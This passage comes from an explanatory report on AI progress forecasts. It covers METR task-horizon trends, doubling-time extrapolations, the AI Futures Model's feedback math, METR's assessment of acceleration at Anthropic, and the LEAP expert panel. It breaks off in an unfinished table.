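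In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to the present 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31 (METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026)). *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post attributes part of the speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures at tasks. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their compute spending, and the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once it had become a larger part.

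That slowdown had not shown up by November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's update that month again found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and a horizon of about one work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March one model was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A work week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is at the top of Cotra's range, although METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

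### Five more years of doubling

Extending the horizon takes one formula:

growth factor = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

The 60 months from December 2026 to December 2031 allow about 8.6 doublings at a seven-month doubling time, which multiplies the horizon by about 380. A four-month doubling time gives 15 doublings and multiplies it by about 33,000. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a work-year. The middle row uses the 170-day doubling time forecast in the August 2025 post for the following two years.

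| Doubling time | Growth by December 2031 | Horizon in December 2031 | Horizon reaches one work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 380 times | About 8 work-years | March 2030 |
| 170 days | 1,700 times | About 34 work-years | July 2029 |
| 4 months | 33,000 times | About 655 work-years | October 2028 |

The horizons for December 2031 differ by a factor of 86, so any single figure for that month depends heavily on the doubling time chosen. The dates in the last column are only 17 months apart. If the trend lasts, AI will be completing year-long software tasks of the kind METR uses by the end of 2030 at any of these doubling times. It is therefore better to forecast when the horizon will pass a useful length than how long it will be on a given date.

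The forecast dates depend less on the starting point than on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating the human times as exact. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates in the table by five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test might change it more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary engineer would need, and recent horizons would be too low.

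The trend could also speed up or slow down. People use much the same skills for a project of a few years as for one of a few months, so an AI model that has mastered month-long tasks might progress quickly to much longer ones. The August 2025 post gave a 10% to 15% chance that this effect would double the pace before models could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, and reported that Kokotajlo's estimate was closer to 35%. A commenter on the post pointed out that progress could instead slow because reinforcement learning needs finished attempts to learn from, and a model might need more than two months to finish one attempt at an eight-month task.

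The longest horizons in the table have no clear meaning, because no single engineer could spend 655 years on a task. Projects of that size need teams, and how long they take depends partly on how well people divide the work. The post predicted that horizons would become hard to interpret much earlier, at around one month with 80% success.

### Too few hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of long ones. Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate Cotra gives as about 12 hours, had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers about 15 months of progress if the task length doubles every four months, and 25 months if it doubles every seven. METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy" in a warning quoted by the newsletter Understanding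 AI.

When a benchmark saturates, the intervals around its estimates usually widen from one model to the next, and the point estimates jump about. In METR's case, the choice of tasks and the way they were timed added to these problems. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Cotra notes that the human completion times for the long ones are more often guesses.

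On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new collection with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Adding longer tasks helps for a while, but the hours needed to time people on them rise as fast as the horizon does. Four attempts at a week-long task take 160 hours of an engineer's time. Four attempts at a year-long task would take 8,000 hours, and would take a year to finish even if four engineers worked at the same time. METR will probably have to rely more on estimated task lengths, so the data will be weakest for the longest horizons.

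The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted AI models' results on tasks held back from the analysis better than METR's did. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but other parts of the scale may also be unusually easy or hard to cross, and there is little data yet on tasks that take weeks.

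### Tidy tasks and messy work

Until the November update, METR's tasks had clear instructions and a program to check the result. Much of a researcher's work has neither. In November METR also tested AI models on tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, because it works best where a computer can check the answer immediately.

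OpenAI published data on its agents' work for its own researchers in *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents complete 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, The Rundown AI reports in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That implies a 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, of very roughly two to four hours. This is perhaps a tenth to a twentieth of the work-week horizon that METR measured.

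If the gap stays at ten to twenty times, AI would reach the same points on messy work as on tidy tasks, only later. A gap of that size is 3.3 to 4.3 doublings, so the delay would be about 13 to 17 months at a four-month doubling time, or two to two and a half years at seven months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is larger and growing. At an 80% success rate, Naam found that horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend. If that continues, horizons on messy work will take longer to double than benchmark horizons, and adding a fixed delay to the benchmark trend will not correct the forecast.

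The growing gap would be the more important finding, but it depends on a few months of data. Naam also estimated these models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR measurements. Impossible tasks are another problem, because if a quarter of the tasks researchers give an agent cannot be done as described, no model can reach 80% success.

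Still, other evidence suggests that the gap itself is real. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasts of AI performance on well-specified software tasks therefore deserve much more confidence than forecasts of its performance in an ordinary research job, even when both come from the same chart.

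### If computing power grows more slowly

The limits on chips and money after 2030 affect the task horizon too. The August 2025 post forecast that growth in compute would start slowing around 2029, and gave this as one reason not to put much trust in a four-year extrapolation.

If progress depends only on how many times compute doubles each year, the effect of a slowdown is simple to estimate. Growth of 4.5-fold a year is about 2.2 doublings, and growth of 2.3-fold, the projected rate for installed chips, is about 1.2. Progress would slow to about 55% of its earlier speed, so a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would become nearly 13 months, and a four-month one about seven. If the change came at the end of 2029, the horizon would grow about 130-fold by December 2031 instead of 380-fold in the seven-month case, and about 5,000-fold instead of 33,000-fold in the four-month case. Starting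 from 40 hours, it would still reach between two and a half and 100 work-years. A slowdown that late affects the 2031 figure less than the choice of doubling time does, but it would greatly lower forecasts for 2035.

People often reply that better algorithms will fill the gap by getting more out of each calculation. In this example, algorithms would have to improve about twofold a year on top of their present rate (4.5 divided by 2.3 is about two). Epoch AI sees no particular reason to expect algorithmic progress to accelerate, and thinks that if it did, companies would probably want even more compute. It also cites some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of compute to develop better algorithms. If so, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth.

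Reasoning models are a partial counterexample. Before late 2024, giving a model more computing time to work on a question was usually an inefficient way to improve its answers. A new training method then made it far more effective. Many researchers had predicted that something like this would be needed, but the size and timing of the improvement were hard to foresee. Another such breakthrough could make up for several years of slower growth in compute, and Epoch AI counts this among the main uncertainties in its forecast. AI systems might also find such improvements themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is directly relevant to that possibility, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

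## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

The pace of AI progress depends on how many people the companies employ, how much computing power they have for experiments, and how hard the next improvement is to find. If AI systems take over part of the research, progress may speed up, and a forecast fitted to past data would then be too slow. But the extra research effort may achieve little if good ideas run short or experiments have to wait for chips. People who model this feedback try to work out which effect is stronger.

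### The feedback in equations

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the overall capability of an AI system as a product:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency is how much more a developer gets out of each calculation than older methods would have given. A company can buy training compute, but its researchers have to discover the improvements in efficiency, which takes labour and computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, combines those two inputs with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

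research output = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but doubling the labour alone multiplies it by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, because many of the new ideas can't be tested until chips are free.

Past progress matters because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one take *d* times as much research output. Suppose also that AI does all the labour and the number of chips stays fixed, so doubling efficiency doubles the AI labour by letting the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then multiplies the pace of progress by 1.46/*d*. The values of *d* in this table are invented.

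| *d* | Change in pace | If one doubling takes 6 months, the next takes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 times | 5.3 months | Speeds up |
| 1.46 | None | 6 months | Stays steady |
| 2 | 0.73 times | 8.2 months | Fades |

In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an unlimited number of them would fit into about four and a half years. Physical limits would stop the process well before then, but this is roughly what people mean by an "intelligence explosion".

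A single number, *r*, can describe the strength of the loop. Each doubling of software efficiency adds AI labour, which makes *r* further doublings possible. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the table, *r* is 1.45, 1 and 0.55.

When *r* is below 1, the loop still speeds up software progress as long as companies keep adding people and chips, but it does not cause an explosion. Each doubling that comes from this outside growth leads to *r* further doublings, which lead to *r*² more, and so on. In the long run, software progress is 1/(1 − *r*) times as fast as it would be without the feedback, or about 2.2 times as fast for *r* = 0.55.

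### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates this loop through several milestones. The first is the automated coder (AC), which exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) come later.

In the simulation, AI that codes better lets the company run more experiments, and AI with better "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) gets more out of each one. The resulting software improvements combine with growth in training compute to raise effective compute, which further improves the AI's coding and taste. Each uncertain input has a range of values, and the simulation runs many times with different values from those ranges.

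No theory establishes how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so the AI Futures Project estimates it with an anchor, a measurable quantity that it extrapolates to the level at which an automated coder seems likely. The original anchor was METR's task horizon. In its April 2026 update, the project reports that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

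The doubling time matters more than the required horizon. A horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours) is 11 doublings from a horizon of one hour. That takes about 60 months at the old doubling time and 44 at Kokotajlo's new one. Requiring three work-years instead of one adds only about six months at the faster pace.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged two serious weaknesses of this anchor. It is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up as effective compute grows. The group therefore added two more anchors, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

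The authors prefer coding uplift. A simple version of it assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder (AC) arrives. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. Raising the uplift at AC to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 adds almost a year, and a ten-month doubling time adds 21 months.

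The five-month doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months, but one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, inflated the rise. Correcting for it gives about three and a half months. A fair argument for using the surveys is that staff who always exaggerate by the same amount would still report the right growth rate. But enthusiasm for coding agents may have grown along with the agents' abilities, which would make the measured growth too fast.

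Revenue is a useful measure because it reflects what customers actually pay. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the leading companies' revenue growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth rate had risen.

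All three anchors gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. Their personal forecasts for an automated coder still differed a lot:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

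These three people built the model together and had access to the same evidence, so their disagreement about the late dates is a reason not to treat the model's output as a single result.

### From AI 2027 to the November update

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional US company automates coding in early 2027 and the rest of AI research later that year. The group has since moved its forecast dates later, then earlier again.

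| Date | Main reason for the change | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2026 | New AI Futures Model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in task horizons | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Coding uplift and revenue anchors | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November, all the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, would probably arrive during 2027. Lifland's forecast had moved by at least two years in twelve weeks. Large revisions can be reasonable, and Lifland's wide August range allowed for this one. But someone planning for 2032 should expect the forecast to move again, possibly by as much and in the other direction.

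### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, was the biggest reason for that shift. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time jobs. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

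METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |
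| Growth in Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Another question is whether progress sped up or only jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady rate of progress. The internal models in METR's data make that interpretation much harder to defend.

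METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

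Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, two of the most useful inputs for a model of the feedback loop. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

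METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR could lose future access if it criticises redactions, and that risk might make it more cautious in what it says about a company.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

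### How twice as fast became 2027

Lifland and colleagues used METR's findings to estimate an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI systems helping with the research. The estimate takes 80% of an extra 0.9, which is about 0.7, and adds it to the normal rate of 1. The same calculation gives about 1.3 if the all-developer figure of 1.4 is right, and 2.6 at the top of METR's range.

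An acceleration of 1.7 implies a much larger speed-up for researchers, because their labour is only one input. Cotra estimated how large it would have to be for overall progress to double:

1. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so software efficiency has to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. This amounts to assuming that training compute used to provide between a third and a half of progress. Cotra widened the range to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty.
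2. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. After several months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas, so the speed-up now has to be larger still. Cotra guessed about ten times.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12 times, in informal polls. Cotra found the match surprisingly close, but both figures are very uncertain.

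Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid 2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
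| Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but they are not independent, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic. Four of the methods simply extend a recent trend. Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is one of the main points in dispute.

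The last row uses only the existing simulation runs in which AI-driven acceleration reached 1.7 in November 2026. Such runs were rare, and even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by then was less than 4%. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May moved the predicted dates later, because it made the recent growth less steep.

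If an event that a model gave less than a 4% chance appears to happen, the model or the measurement may be wrong, or something unlikely may have happened. Raising a probability from 4% to 50% requires evidence that is 24 times as likely if acceleration is at least 1.7 as it is if acceleration is lower. METR's public evidence, with a plausible range that extends down to 1.3, looks too weak to do that alone.

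But there are good reasons to drop the 4%. The authors now think their model was wrong in some way, and the simple extrapolations do not depend on its old probabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment. A large revision was therefore justified, but the evidence does not support treating 1.7 as a known fact and filtering on it.

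### Is AI causing the acceleration?

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed position on what they imply. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress under Greenblatt's model would be 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI.

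Anthropic would also have had good reason to spend more on experiments, because researchers who produce ideas faster need more computing power to test them. In a later article, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration if Anthropic increased experimental compute in proportion to its researchers' speed. A rough check using Greenblatt's exponents gives a similar result, since labour would account for 55% of the joint effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

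This objection is strong, but it depends on what Anthropic did with its chips, which is not public. A company cannot always get more chips when it wants them. METR also saw redacted evidence that might have answered the question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they allocate compute, which would help outsiders settle the question.

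The cause of the acceleration matters for forecasts because a company has a limited number of chips it can move from other work to research. If extra experimental compute caused half of the acceleration, part of the acceleration may fade once the company has no more chips to spare.

Tadepalli also doubts the reported speed-ups. Tadepalli had earlier shown that making each researcher seven times as fast would explain most of METR's result. In Greenblatt's model, this would multiply research output by 7^0.55, or 2.9. Losing 91% of experimental compute would divide output by about the same amount, so Anthropic should be willing to give up that much compute to keep its AI. By a similar calculation, it should be willing to fire 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both claims.

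OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of compute or 40% of headcount. Both imply that the newer AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, which in Greenblatt's model speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. The comparison leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Anthropic's researchers may benefit more than OpenAI's. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not that much higher.

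Other evidence suggests caution about self-reports. METR (2026) distinguishes speed from value in its survey of AI users. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts that nobody would otherwise have made has worked much faster without adding ten times the value. METR (2026) also found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the survey was small and such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

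Measurements of output have similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions and if code quality has not changed, the figure still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree.

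An uplift of two would be well above OpenAI's 1.3 and far below the 12 from Anthropic's polls. In Greenblatt's formula, it raises research output by 46%, too little to explain METR's result unless something else also contributed substantially. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but not a precise estimate of how much.

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models have brought it back among the leaders, as evidence that AI assistance doesn't yet largely determine who is ahead. If it did, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli accepts that the gap between the companies' internal models may still be large. Google DeepMind also has enormous computing resources, so its recovery doesn't show that AI assistance is unimportant.

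### Whether progress would keep accelerating

Automating AI research would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam argued that the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam reasoned that real research is harder than benchmarks, each further gain needs exponentially more resources, and ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be necessary just to keep progress at its present pace. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data.

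If Naam's measure of strength corresponds to *r*, the estimate puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2. In the long run, feedback would then make software progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's estimate, published less than six weeks later, is well above that. This is a serious problem for the claim that nothing unusual was happening, but it doesn't refute the one about the strength of the loop. A sudden increase in AI labour speeds up research immediately, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas takes longer to slow it down, so one fast year can occur even when *r* is low.

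Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps and draws a different conclusion about each:

1. Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than he had believed.
2. More labour raises total research output. Progress has roughly doubled without a shortage of compute holding it back, which counts against economists who expected such a shortage to stop any acceleration. A shortage could still do so later.
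3. More research output improves AI. Davidson thinks this step is a little stronger than he had believed, because methods such as reinforcement learning made progress easier.

The argument about the second step depends on Davidson's assumption that only labour growth has accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that growth in experimental compute accelerated too, the past year was a much weaker test of whether a compute shortage would slow progress. Davidson revised his forecast strongly toward earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

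A superhuman AI researcher also has to lead to TED-AI, an AI that is better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, but they do not expect the superhuman researcher until 2027. If both arrive on that schedule, the step between them can take only months. Tadepalli replies that METR studied AI research and found nothing that bears on this step.

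In many occupations, useful data are scarce and there is no quick test of whether the work was good. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research and development is not enough to produce superintelligence. A defender of the AI Futures Model can answer that learning from scarce data is an AI research problem, which a superhuman researcher would be unusually good at solving. But even a system that learns quickly has to wait months to see whether a business strategy worked. The probability for TED-AI therefore deserves less confidence than the probability for the superhuman researcher.

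### How the same formula gives 2027, 2030 or 2037

Inputs that informed people could defend can produce very different dates in the coding-uplift formula. The calculations below start in December 2026, put the automated coder at an uplift of 20, and assume that slower compute growth from December 2029 cuts the pace to 55% of what it was.

| Setting | Coding uplift now | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Automated coder arrives |
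|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 3.5 months | September 2027 |
| Middle | 2 | 10 months | Late 2030 |
| Slow | 1.3 | 14 months | Early 2037 |

The fast setting uses the average answer that Anthropic's staff gave in April and the corrected growth rate from their surveys. The middle setting keeps Kokotajlo's August estimate of current uplift but makes his doubling time twice as long, in case staff have become more inclined to exaggerate.

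The slow setting starts from the uplift of 1.3 implied by OpenAI's survey. An earlier METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Going from 1.2 to 1.3 over about eight months implies that the uplift above 1 doubles roughly every 14 months. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants and questions.

A superhuman AI researcher would come after these dates because it also needs research taste. With the fast setting, it could still arrive around the end of 2027 if AI already chooses experiments about as well as a median researcher. This is the case in the median run that Lifland and colleagues kept after filtering. With the slow setting, it would probably arrive in the late 2030s, or later if a shortage of chips for experiments slows research.

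By June 2027 the three settings predict coding uplifts of about 11, 2.5 and 1.4. A good experiment comparing programmers with and without AI could easily distinguish these predictions. But recruiting participants is difficult, since METR found that programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

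## Asking experts, skilled forecasters and AI systems

Informed people can choose inputs to the coding-uplift formula that put the arrival of the automated coder in 2027 or in 2037. A survey of them can show how opinion is distributed and whether it moves as evidence comes in, though not which inputs are right. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the first continuing survey of this kind among AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the 2050 date for AGI. Since June 2025, panel members have answered five or six questions about once a month, and the institute plans to run these "waves" for at least three years. The institute repeats some questions to see who has changed their mind.

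### Choosing the people

The institute wanted experts policymakers were likely to consult, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Most earlier surveys had gone to people who had published at AI conferences, but LEAP's organisers also invited economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy organisations. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

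Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part. Of the participants, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of the people originally invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. The main results hardly changed when Murphy and colleagues gave under-represented groups more weight to correct for these differences.

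Weighting survey responses cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. Suppose engineers who have used unreleased models expect faster progress, but the busiest of them ignore surveys. Those who answer will then be unrepresentative, however much weight they get.

The four groups of experts gave much the same forecasts. The institute counted statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons between groups, when chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the common view that economists are sceptical and company staff enthusiastic, although groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences.

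It is also unclear whether to prefer subject experts or people with a good forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that came due by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. LEAP therefore surveys both groups and reports their forecasts separately.

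### Getting careful answers

Experts receive about $167 per survey, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. It calculates the prizes with proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one such rule. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Saying 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

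The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about eight minutes per question, while the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Eight minutes is more than Tetlock's forecasters spent on each country, but it is little time for a question about how a technology will develop over 15 years.

Wording can matter more than any of this. In a study that the institute published in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed some rare events for comparison, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Few questions are that sensitive to wording, but survey designers can't know which ones are until they try two versions.

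For uncertain quantities, LEAP asks each panelist for a median, a low value that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. For the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the median answers were 18%, 9% and 28%, respectively. These answers give little information about extremes, which matter most to a reader concerned with very fast progress. Someone who gives a high value of 28% might think reaching 60% is almost impossible, or might give it a one-in-ten chance.

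### What the panel expected in spring 2026

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040, measured on the Technological Richter Scale. This ten-level ranking, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium").

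| Group | Average level expected in summer 2025 | Average level expected in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These averages come from people who answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than that. The small overall rise therefore averages out some large moves in both directions. Opinion also became more concentrated. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

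Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict whether their next revision will be up or down, because their forecast should already include any change they can foresee. A single upward revision doesn't show that the panel's forecasts were too low, but if the panel revises upward every time, they probably were from the start.

The same wave included the question about AGI. Under LEAP's strict definition, AI must beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in every desk job. AI is compared with how people performed in 2025, so the standard will not rise as professionals improve with AI's help. The dates in the table apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely, so the last column shows each probability multiplied by 80%.

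| AGI by | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | About 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | About 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | About 60% |

The overall probability passes 50% around 2057 if we interpolate linearly between the last two rows. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

Multiplying medians in this way is only approximate, because the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other. Take three invented panelists:

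| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if before 2100 | By 2039 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
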